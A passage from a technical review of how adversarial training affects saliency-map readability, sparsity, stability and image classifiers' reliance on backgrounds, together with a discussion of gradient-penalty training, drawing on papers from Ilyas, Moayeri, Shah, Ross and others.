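where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is the dual norm of the L-infinity norm, meaning the most that a perturbation of size one can change the score. (An L2 budget gives $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ instead, since the L2 norm is its own dual.) Increasing the weight on a feature by one unit raises the score for the correct label by the feature's average agreement with the label, $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y x_i]$, but lets the attacker do $\epsilon$ more damage. In the toy problem, a weak feature gains 0.03 and costs 0.06. The strong feature gains 0.90 and also costs 0.06, so it stays.

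Chalasani and colleagues proved a version of this for convex losses, such as the logistic loss, and for groups of features that are independent of the other features once the label is known. On average, a training step shrinks a group's weights whenever $\epsilon$ exceeds the group's strength, and shrinks them more when the excess is larger.

Do photographs contain such features? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they do. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, and call it useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst permitted change:

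$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images but loses or reverses this relationship under attack.

To test whether networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues added a small perturbation to each training image that made a standard network misclassify it, for example a dog as a cat. They then gave the image the wrong class as its label, so the dataset looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they chose the target classes at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. When every class had a fixed target, so that all dogs became "cats", it reached 43.7%. The fixed version is more convincing, because a network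 that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would do badly on the ordinary test set. The useful information must have come mostly from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues also made the opposite dataset. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. A network trained on these images in the standard way had good accuracy on the ordinary test set, with or without an attack. They do not claim that all adversarial examples exploit useful features, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of some that don't.

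If a standard network relies on thousands of faint patterns spread across the picture, its speckled saliency map may be faithful to what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of such a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people. Smoothing the map afterwards makes it easier to read by hiding some of what the network uses. Adversarial training instead changes the network itself.

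Their mathematical model shows how adversarial training changes the direction of the gradient. Two classes have Gaussian distributions with opposite centres, and the most accurate linear classifier sets its weights by dividing each coordinate of one centre by that coordinate's variance. If that centre is at (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the gradient points along (1, 10), almost entirely along the coordinate in which the centres are closest together. Adversarial training acts roughly as if every variance were larger. Adding 1 to both variances gives a gradient of about (0.5, 0.1), which is much closer to the direction of the line joining the centres. Moving an image along this gradient makes it look more like the other class, as in the large-budget attacks of Tsipras and colleagues.

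### Sparse maps and maps that resemble the image

The penalty $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ also explains why L-infinity training leaves few bright pixels. The penalty grows at the same rate however small a weight already is, so training pushes the weight all the way towards zero if its feature doesn't help classification enough to offset the penalty. For a one-layer network, Chalasani and colleagues showed that a feature's Integrated Gradients score is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so sparse weights give sparse maps.

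In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Gong, Dou and Farnia, in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), approximate the loss near an image by a straight line, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) \approx \ell(f_\theta(x),y) + \epsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big\|_1.$$

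When the perturbation budget is small, adversarial training is therefore close to explanation-guided learning with a penalty on every pixel and no guide map. The approximation gets worse as the budget or the curvature of the loss grows.

Chalasani and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when a single pixel has the entire score. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index for Integrated Gradients by 0.081 and lowered clean accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. An L1 penalty on the network's weights raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 points. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 and the L1 penalty raised it by 0.004. In one-layer models of tabular data, however, the two methods did about equally well. This fits the approximation above, since in a deep network penalizing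 the weights no longer amounts to penalizing the gradient.

Gong and colleagues used the same relationship in reverse: they chose the penalty they wanted on the map, then derived the attacker that would produce it. Limiting the attacker's total change within each patch favours maps made of connected patches over scattered pixels. Another attacker can change each value freely up to a limit, with a growing penalty beyond it, which should make the sparse pattern more stable. They also tried penalising changes less on pixels that an expert's attention map marks as unimportant, which reduces the gradients at those pixels. Sparser maps are not necessarily more accurate. On synthetic images with a known correct map, scored at three levels of importance, their L1 version found 6.4% of what it should have, compared with 9.9% for standard training.

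Sparsity alone would not make a map resemble the picture. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured the resemblance by the alignment

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x\cdot\nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|_2},$$

where $S$ is the score of the predicted class. For a linear two-class model without a constant term, this is exactly the L2 distance from the image to the decision boundary. An image with two pixels of value 3 and 4 lies 3 units from the boundary if the weights are (1, 0), and 5 units, the largest possible distance, if the weights are themselves proportional to (3, 4). In such a model, moving the boundary away from an image therefore makes the gradient look more like that image.

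The relationship is looser in deep networks. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with penalties of different strengths on the input gradient, rather than with adversarial training. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the more robust networks had a higher median alignment, though it levelled off on MNIST. But across individual ImageNet pictures within one network, alignment and robustness had no visible correlation, which they attributed to the strong non-linearity of ImageNet networks. A clear map for one photograph is therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could change its label.

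### Do the bright pixels carry the evidence?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients are more useful for classification than pixels with small ones. Their test, DiffROAR, extends the ROAR benchmark:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$%. Set the other pixels to zero.
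3. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

A positive difference means that the gradients rank more informative pixels higher, and random rankings give a difference of zero on average. For standard networks, the difference was positive for small fully connected networks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and near zero on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). It was negative on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative. Adversarially trained networks had positive differences fairly consistently, and larger training budgets increased them.

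Like ROAR, DiffROAR measures retrained networks, not the original one. Shah and colleagues therefore designed BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the label is known. Each image consists of two 28-by-28-pixel squares, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

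So both kinds of network relied on the digit, but the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the meaningless pattern, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard gradients were marking places where a digit could have been, which they call feature leakage. To check, they put the digit on top in every image, and the standard gradients no longer highlighted the pattern. They also proved that, for a simplified dataset, a very wide network with one hidden layer can have equally large gradients at every position where the signal sometimes appears, regardless of where it is in the given image. The gradient is zero at positions where the signal never appears.

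Weak features don't fully explain the results on BlockMNIST, where adversarial training improved the saliency maps even though the standard network already based its decisions on the correct square. Maps can therefore improve because the network uses different features or because its gradients more accurately reflect the features it already used. Shah and colleagues left open how adversarial training reduces leakage in deep networks.

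### Sparse maps can still be unstable

Chalasani and colleagues proved that, for one-layer models, adversarial training is equivalent to standard training plus a penalty that encourages stable Integrated Gradients. In deep networks, this stability is less dependable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared standard networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added smoothing step. The L-infinity budget was 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The maps were evaluated on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly.

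Adding Gaussian noise to an image without changing the predicted label disturbed the adversarially trained networks' maps less than the standard networks' maps. Bhusal and colleagues call this input-side stability. For output-side stability they used a ratio. Among nearby images with the same predicted label, it takes the largest value of

$$\frac{\text{relative change in the saliency map}}{\text{change in the class scores}},$$

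so a high value means that the map changes a lot while the output barely moves. The table gives this ratio and the Gini index for plain gradient maps.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gini index (higher is sparser) | Output-side ratio (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
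| | Adversarial + smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial + smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial + smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and the output-side ratio worse on all three datasets, and the same happened with Integrated Gradients. This ratio divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output, and it may have worsened partly because of how it is calculated. Suppose a small change to the image alters a standard network's map by 20% and its output by 0.10, giving a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 10% and 0.04, the ratio rises to 2.5 even though the map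 changes less. The measure also divides each pixel's change by its original saliency score, so a sparse map with many scores near zero can produce large values. This would explain how the same networks can look more stable on one measure and less stable on the other.

The proposed remedy, feature-map smoothing, adds a small block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. This added block blurs each activation map with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. The blurring is meant to reduce the sharp curvature of the network's output that makes gradient maps unstable.

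Smoothing lowered the output-side ratio on all three datasets, though on CIFAR-10 only from 2.55 to 2.54. The ratio stayed above that of the standard networks, except possibly for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, where Bhusal and colleagues report both 4.36 and 4.16 for the smoothed network and 4.25 for the standard one. Smoothing also made the maps more stable under Gaussian noise. Faithfulness, measured with ROAD, changed little in most comparisons. It rose from 0.13 to 0.19 for plain gradients on ImageNette and fell from 0.31 to 0.28 for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a mean or median filter brought the ImageNette ratio below that of standard training, but both alternatives made Integrated Gradients maps on Fashion-MNIST less stable than they were with adversarial training alone.

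Bhusal and colleagues then asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without telling them which network had produced which map. The students rated on a five-point scale whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and the averages were 2.08 for standard training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, so even the highest was barely above the middle of the scale. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the standard network's. Some complained that the unsmoothed adversarial maps missed structure around the object. These are judgements of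 plausibility, since the students could not check what each network relied on.

### Why a background can be readable too

A large background is hard for an attacker to flip, as is the calibration patch in the skin photographs. Suppose the average blue value behind a bird is 0.6 over water and 0.3 over land. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.02 can move each average by at most 0.02, which leaves a gap of at least 0.26. If most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, this average is a useful and robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Adversarial training removes features that are weak and easily flipped, which this one is not.

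A classifier that depends on the shore behind the bird could therefore still have a sparse, stable saliency map with crisp edges. Etmann and colleagues' alignment measure would not reveal this dependence either, because it compares the gradient with the whole photograph, including the shore.

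## Can an adversarially robust classifier still rely on the background?

An adversarially robust classifier can still rely on the background, and adversarial training can even increase that reliance compared with standard training. Moayeri and colleagues derived this effect for a linear model in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, then looked for it in twenty adversarially trained networks. Distributional robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when the test images differ from the training images in some natural way, such as showing more waterbirds over land. Several earlier papers had traced adversarial examples to spurious features that an attacker can manipulate. This makes it plausible that training against attacks reduces reliance on faint spurious patterns, but not on a whole background.

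### Why an attack makes spurious features useful

The linear model predicts a number $y$ from a list of features $x$ with a Gaussian distribution:

$$y = w^*\cdot x + \text{noise}.$$

The true weights $w^*$ are zero for every spurious feature. These features correlate with core features, so they can help to predict $y$ on their own, but they add nothing once the core features are known. A model that minimises the average squared error on unaltered data therefore gives them no weight.

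Now suppose an attacker can change $x$ by $\delta$, with a budget of $\epsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm. For a model with weights $w$, the squared error under the worst change is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\epsilon\|w\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction of its existing error. The largest possible push is the attacker's budget times a damage factor, which is the dual norm of the weights, $\|w\|_q$, as in the classifier that Chalasani and colleagues analysed. The damage factor is $\|w\|_2$ for an L2 attacker and $\|w\|_1$ for an L-infinity attacker. An L1 attacker must divide one budget among all the features, so the damage factor is the largest absolute weight.

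If $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the model's error on unaltered data, the average loss under attack is

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(w)=\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_w^2+\Big(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_w+\epsilon\|w\|_q\Big)^2.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, is the average size of a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the expression reduces to $\sigma_w^2$, the ordinary squared error. As $\epsilon$ grows, keeping the damage factor small matters more relative to fitting the data closely. The best weights therefore move away from $w^*$, and some of the weight may go to spurious features.

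For example, suppose there is one core feature, equal to $y$ apart from a little noise, and one spurious feature that copies it exactly in the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the core feature and the weights (1/2, 1/2) use both, but their predictions on the training data are identical. An L2 attacker can change the output by at most the attack budget times the L2 norm of the weights, and spreading the weight reduces that norm from 1 to 0.71. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a budget of 0.5, the adversarial loss falls from 0.34 to 0.19, so adversarial training spreads the weight across both features.

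A spurious feature can lower the adversarial loss even if it is an inexact copy of the core feature. If it is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, equal weights on the two features fit the data worse, but with a budget of 0.5 their adversarial loss is lower than that of the core feature alone (0.30 against 0.34). With a budget of 0.1, the core feature alone has the lower loss (0.036 against 0.080). A less reliable spurious feature thus becomes worth using when the attacker is stronger.

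Against an L-infinity attacker, who can change both features by the full budget at once, the damage factor is 1 for either set of weights. Spreading the weight doesn't help, and it worsens the fit if the copy is noisy. The result changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale, for example if it is always three times the core feature in the training data. A weight of 1/3 on the spurious feature alone then gives the same predictions as before, with a damage factor of 1/3. But if the correlation breaks, so that the core feature is 1 and the spurious feature is −3, this model predicts −1 when the right answer is about 1. L2 training would also favour the larger feature. Among the weights that give the same training predictions, (0.1, 0.3) has the smallest Euclidean length, and it takes 90% of the prediction from the spurious feature.

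Backgrounds can have a very large scale in this sense. In the earlier bird example, a photograph's average blue value is 0.6 over water and 0.3 over land. To move the average halfway from one to the other, an attacker has to change each of perhaps 40,000 background pixels by 0.15. That change has an L-infinity norm of 38 levels out of 255 and an L2 norm of 30. The largest budgets in Moayeri and colleagues' experiments on networks were 8 levels in L-infinity norm and 5 in L2 norm.

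Moayeri and colleagues numerically found the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. With L1 and L2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weight rose with the attack budget. In further L1 simulations, the share levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious, because an L1 attack in effect penalises the largest weight, which favours equal weights. With an L-infinity attack, the model began to use the spurious features only when their scale was increased. The researchers then broke the correlations by adding noise to the way the spurious features depended on the others. Models that used all the features consistently degraded more than models restricted to the core features, regardless of which had performed better before the shift.

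The theory makes two simplifications that matter for photographs. It puts core and spurious features in separate coordinates, whereas a feature such as colour belongs to both the bird and the background. It also describes the optimal weights for adversarial training with unlimited data, which may differ from the weights learned from a finite dataset.

### Tests on ImageNet networks

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two sizes of a common convolutional network, which other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Each size had ten adversarially trained versions, five with L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five with L-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The baselines were the same two networks with standard training. The table compares the ten networks trained with each norm against the baselines on background swaps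 and noise tests.

| Test | L2 training | L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|
| Background gap on ImageNet-9 | Larger than the baseline in 9 of 10 networks | Larger in 5 of 10 |
| Gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds on Waterbirds | Larger in all 10 | Larger in 6 of 10 |
| Relative foreground sensitivity on RIVAL10 | Falls as the budget grows | Falls |
| Relative core sensitivity on ImageNet | Falls as the budget grows | No consistent fall |

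The evidence is strong for L2 training and mixed for L-infinity training, as the linear model predicts. The two gaps also tended to grow with the budget. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains why L-infinity training lowered sensitivity to the object on RIVAL10 but not on ImageNet. RIVAL10 has ten classes with rather different backgrounds. With ImageNet's thousand classes, a smaller change can make a background fit some wrong class, so the spurious features have a smaller scale.

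Adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy, which makes their accuracy drops harder to compare with the baseline's. The ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 reached 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 75.8% for the baseline. A less accurate network tends to show a smaller absolute drop, so absolute drops probably understate the robust network's relative reliance on the background. As a share of accuracy on Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the same class, its drop on random backgrounds was 18.9%, about twice the baseline's 9.7%.

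In the Waterbirds experiment, Moayeri and colleagues kept the ImageNet features fixed and trained only a final linear layer on the bird images, so they measured how readily that layer picks up background information from robust features. A network adversarially trained on Waterbirds from the start might behave differently.

They also compared two benchmarks that make ImageNet classes harder to recognise. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to the whole image, which leaves the link between object and background intact. ObjectNet consists of photographs that workers took in their own homes, showing household objects in unusual places and positions. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of ordinary ImageNet accuracy for all the networks, but on ObjectNet the fraction was lower for the adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks therefore lost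 extra accuracy only on the benchmark that separates objects from their usual surroundings. However, ObjectNet is a less direct test of background reliance than ImageNet-9, because it also changes rotation and viewpoint, which alter how the object itself looks.

The same pattern appeared in other architectures. In a wider ResNet-50, training with an L2 budget of 5 increased the background gap by half. Five other types of network, each trained with an L2 budget of 3, gave similar results. But some L-infinity versions of the wider ResNet seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the standard version did. The linear model can explain why L-infinity training would ignore a spurious feature, but Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why reliance would fall below the level of standard training.

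If spurious features make a classifier harder to attack, adding one to the data should raise adversarial accuracy even without adversarial training. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. By adding 0.25 to one colour channel, they made most images in five of the classes redder and most in the other five greener, and they gave the remaining images the opposite tint. They made versions of the dataset with different shares of images in the usual tint for their class, up to 95%. They then trained a ResNet-18 on each version in the standard way and attacked it on test images with the same mix of tints.

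A stronger correlation raised clean accuracy, as expected, since the tint narrows the choice to five classes. It raised accuracy under attack more, and the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large as on clean images. A similar experiment with brightness gave the same result. The tint is artificial, but background correlations had a similar effect when the researchers fine-tuned networks on the two versions of ImageNet-9. Networks trained and tested on same-class backgrounds did better than networks trained and tested on random ones, and in nearly all cases the advantage was larger under attack. In these experiments the correlation also held in the test images, so a classifier's adversarial accuracy on the usual test set can be high partly because it uses the background.

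### When L-infinity training reduces the reliance

The unexplained L-infinity cases are the subject of a later analysis. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a two-class problem with one core and one spurious feature, each forming two Gaussian clusters. The core feature's cluster always matches the label. The spurious feature's cluster matches it with probability $\zeta$, which is 0.5 if there is no correlation and 0.95 in the Waterbirds training set. The other quantity they vary is separability, which for feature $n$ is

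$$m_n=\mu_n^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n,$$

where the cluster centres are at $\mu_n$ and $-\mu_n$ and $\Sigma_n$ is the covariance within a cluster. For a single number with a standard deviation of 1, centres at ±2 give a separability of 4. The sign of the number then identifies the cluster about 98% of the time, compared with 84% for centres at ±1.

Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the weights do. Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages:

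1. Fit the most accurate linear classifier to the unaltered training data.
2. Use that classifier to perturb every training example once towards the wrong label.
3. Fit a second linear classifier to the perturbed data.
4. Compare both classifiers on unaltered test data in which the spurious feature has no correlation with the label.

The first classifier gives the direction of the attack. An L-infinity attacker moves every coordinate by the same amount, while an L2 attacker moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight. To make the two attacks comparable, Wang and colleagues multiply the L2 budget by the square root of the number of coordinates.

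In the settings solved, which had centres between 0.5 and 3 and an L-infinity budget of 0.01, L2 perturbations generally lowered accuracy on the balanced test data. L-infinity perturbations also lowered accuracy when the spurious feature was more separable than the core feature and strongly correlated with the label. L-infinity perturbations could raise accuracy when the correlation was moderate, over a broad range of separabilities, or when the correlation was strong and the core feature was more separable.

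Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the core feature's centres are at ±1 and the spurious feature's at ±2. If the spurious feature matches the label 60% of the time, its average agreement with the label is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, compared with 1 for the core feature. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from both. This removes a quarter of the spurious feature's agreement but only a tenth of the core feature's, so the spurious feature becomes less useful relative to the core feature. If the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, its agreement is 1.8 and falls by only about 6%, so it becomes relatively more useful. An L2 attacker puts more of the perturbation on the features the first classifier uses most. If that classifier relies mainly on the core feature, the attack weakens the core feature most, which makes the spurious one relatively more useful.

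Wang and colleagues checked the analysis on synthetic Gaussian data with two coordinates. The two-stage procedure matched the theory, apart from some scattered gains under L2 that they attribute to noise. Ordinary adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, gave similar results, so the two-stage method is a reasonable stand-in for it when the classifier is linear. They did not test the analysis on photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a bird and its background are for a deep network. Their perturbation budget was very small compared with the distance between the clusters. The analysis therefore may explain why the L-infinity networks that relied less on backgrounds did so, but it cannot yet predict which networks will.

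### Other benchmarks and newer networks

Cut-and-paste tests use artificial images, so their results may not hold for real photographs. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected 75 photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes that contain a spurious feature without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. A network's score is the probability that it assigns a higher class probability to a test image of the class than to one of these photographs, averaged over the classes. A network that ignored the spurious features would score close to 1.

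Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 0.630 and 0.651, while a ResNet-50 with standard training scored 0.851. This large difference may have causes other than adversarial training. The robust networks classified only about 57% and 58% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81% for the standard network, and more accurate networks tended to score better. Neuhaus and colleagues had also found the spurious features by examining one of the two robust networks, and they used it, along with three other networks, to select the photographs. The second robust network was not used in the selection and did almost as badly, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

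*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) controls better for accuracy. It ranked the validation images in each of 357 ImageNet classes by how strongly spurious cues appeared in them, then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images in each class. All 89 networks did worse without the cues, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. Adversarially trained networks were less accurate on the cue-free images than the general trend would predict from their accuracy on the cue-rich images.

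But the variance of the gap was 3.1 times as large between classes as between networks, so the training data seem to matter more than the training method. The reliance was also fairly easy to reduce. For five networks, one of them adversarially trained, the researchers retrained only the last layer on the 100 images per class with the weakest cues. This brought the gap below 5 points, so the earlier layers must already have contained enough information about the objects. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points.

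*ObjectCompose* (2024) used an image generator to repaint the background around an object while leaving the object unchanged. Adversarially trained ResNets lost a lot of accuracy when the new backgrounds were ordinary scenes, colours or textures. Adversarial training did help against backgrounds optimised to fool a classifier, where networks trained with larger perturbation budgets did better.

More recent work shows that newer architectures still rely on the background, though the networks tested had no adversarial training. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut out the rectangle around each ImageNet object, filled the hole, and pasted the rectangle back at different sizes and positions. They tested a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other. When the object was in the centre and half as wide as the image, the transformer's accuracy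 was 71.3% on the original background and 46.4% on a random one. When the object was a quarter as wide as the image, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 7.2%. A ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern. These results fit the idea that scale matters, since shrinking the object leaves more of the evidence in the background.

Inverse adversarial training, a variant of adversarial training, may introduce a background bias. It also creates an easier version of each image, perturbed to make the network more confident in the correct label, and trains the network to respond to the adversarial example as it does to the easier one. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, found that Grad-CAM maps from such a network overlapped the background more than maps from ordinary adversarial training, especially when the inverse perturbation was strong. The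 extra confidence apparently comes partly from the background. This evidence comes from saliency maps, so it is weaker than evidence from swapping backgrounds.

An earlier method, from *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024), removes this bias by subtracting the class scores that the network gives to the background alone. Luo and colleagues object that some backgrounds are useful. When they removed the backgrounds from 50 images per ImageNet class, accuracy dropped for many classes but barely changed or even rose for others. Their method therefore estimates for each image how much of the background's contribution to subtract. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1% to 54.6% on CIFAR-10, and by 1.3 points for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

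Better accuracy under attack doesn't show that the network relies less on misleading backgrounds. One reason for doubt is that the formula behind the estimate counts a background as helpful whenever a separate classifier gives the correct label a higher probability for the whole image than for the background alone. If that classifier gives "heron" a probability of 0.95 for the full photograph and 0.85 for the water alone, the formula counts the water as helpful and subtracts almost nothing, even though the 0.85 shows that the classifier relies heavily on the water.

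High adversarial accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a classifier relies on meaningful features. Adversarial training can increase or decrease reliance on the background, depending on the norm, the scale and separability of the background compared with the object, and how often the two appear together in the training data. In experiments, L2 training mostly increases this reliance, while L-infinity training increases it in some cases and decreases it in others.

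## Does supervising saliency maps make a classifier robust?

Adversarial training often makes saliency maps more readable. Several research groups have tested the reverse by supervising saliency maps during training and then measuring accuracy under attack. The result depends on which pixels the saliency penalty covers. Penalizing saliency only on irrelevant pixels should give little protection against an attacker who can change every pixel. Penalizing the whole map can give some protection, largely because it also limits how much the network's output can change.

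### The loss in *Right for the Right Reasons*

Much of explanation-guided learning goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For image $n$, let $x_{nd}$ be its $d$-th input value, $\hat y_{nk}$ the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ a number that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They minimise

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\Big(m_{nd}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\lambda_2\underbrace{\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}.$$

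The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the masked gradient penalty described earlier, with $m_{nd}$ set to 1 for irrelevant inputs. Squaring the gradients treats positive and negative values alike and penalizes one large gradient more than several small ones. The third term is a standard regularizer to reduce overfitting.

The penalty uses log probabilities because the gradient of the probability itself is largest near the decision boundary and can almost vanish elsewhere. The gradient of the log probability is more even, and Ross and colleagues found that it worked best.

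Researchers usually choose the $\lambda_1$ that gives the best accuracy on held-out validation images, but if those images contain the same shortcut, this favours a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

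Ross and colleagues tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, which adds a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training images and is random in the test images. A small network with standard training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 55% on the test set. Training with the loss and masks marking the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary MNIST. This shows robustness to a broken correlation, but Ross and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks and mentioned adversarial examples only as a subject for future work.

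### Three penalties that are easy to confuse

If the mask is 1 everywhere, the penalty applies to all input gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a similar penalty as a defence by adding $\lambda\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2^2$, the squared size of the loss gradient scaled by $\lambda$, to the classification loss. Drucker and Le Cun had proposed this penalty in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data.

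The difference matters because a small L-infinity attack raises the loss by roughly $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Suppose this sum is 60 over the lesion in a skin photograph and 40 over the rest. With a budget of 0.02, the attacker can raise the loss by about 2.0. A masked penalty that removes every gradient outside the lesion reduces this increase to 1.2, or to somewhat more if the network responds more strongly to the lesion because it can no longer use the surroundings. A penalty that halves all the gradients reduces it to 1.0. But both penalties control only the slope at the training image, and the loss may rise more steeply a short distance away.

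Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They attacked each network with FGSM examples generated against the other networks and against itself. Gradient-penalised networks resisted the other networks' examples well. At perturbation budgets above 0.3, the value used in adversarial training, they generally did better than adversarially trained networks. However, gradient-penalised networks seemed vulnerable to examples generated against themselves. On SVHN, combining the two defences gave the best accuracy against attacks aimed at the network itself, an early sign that the two kinds of training might complement each other.

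The accuracy tests used FGSM and a version of it that aims for a chosen wrong label, both weak attacks by current standards. For two stronger attacks, Ross and Doshi-Velez asked 11 people what the altered images showed, because some of the digits had come to resemble the attacker's target. On MNIST, people chose the target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images that fooled the gradient-penalised network, compared with 2.0% for the standard network. The study was too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that the penalty changed which features an attacker had to alter.

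The third penalty, robust attribution regularisation, limits how much an attacker can change the saliency map. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, add it to the loss as follows:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big\|_1.$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ is the list of Integrated Gradients scores for the loss along the straight line from the original image $x$ to the altered image $x'$. The scores divide the change in loss among the pixels, so their sum is $\ell(x',y)-\ell(x,y)$. If the plain sum replaces the L1 norm and $\lambda=1$, the objective becomes

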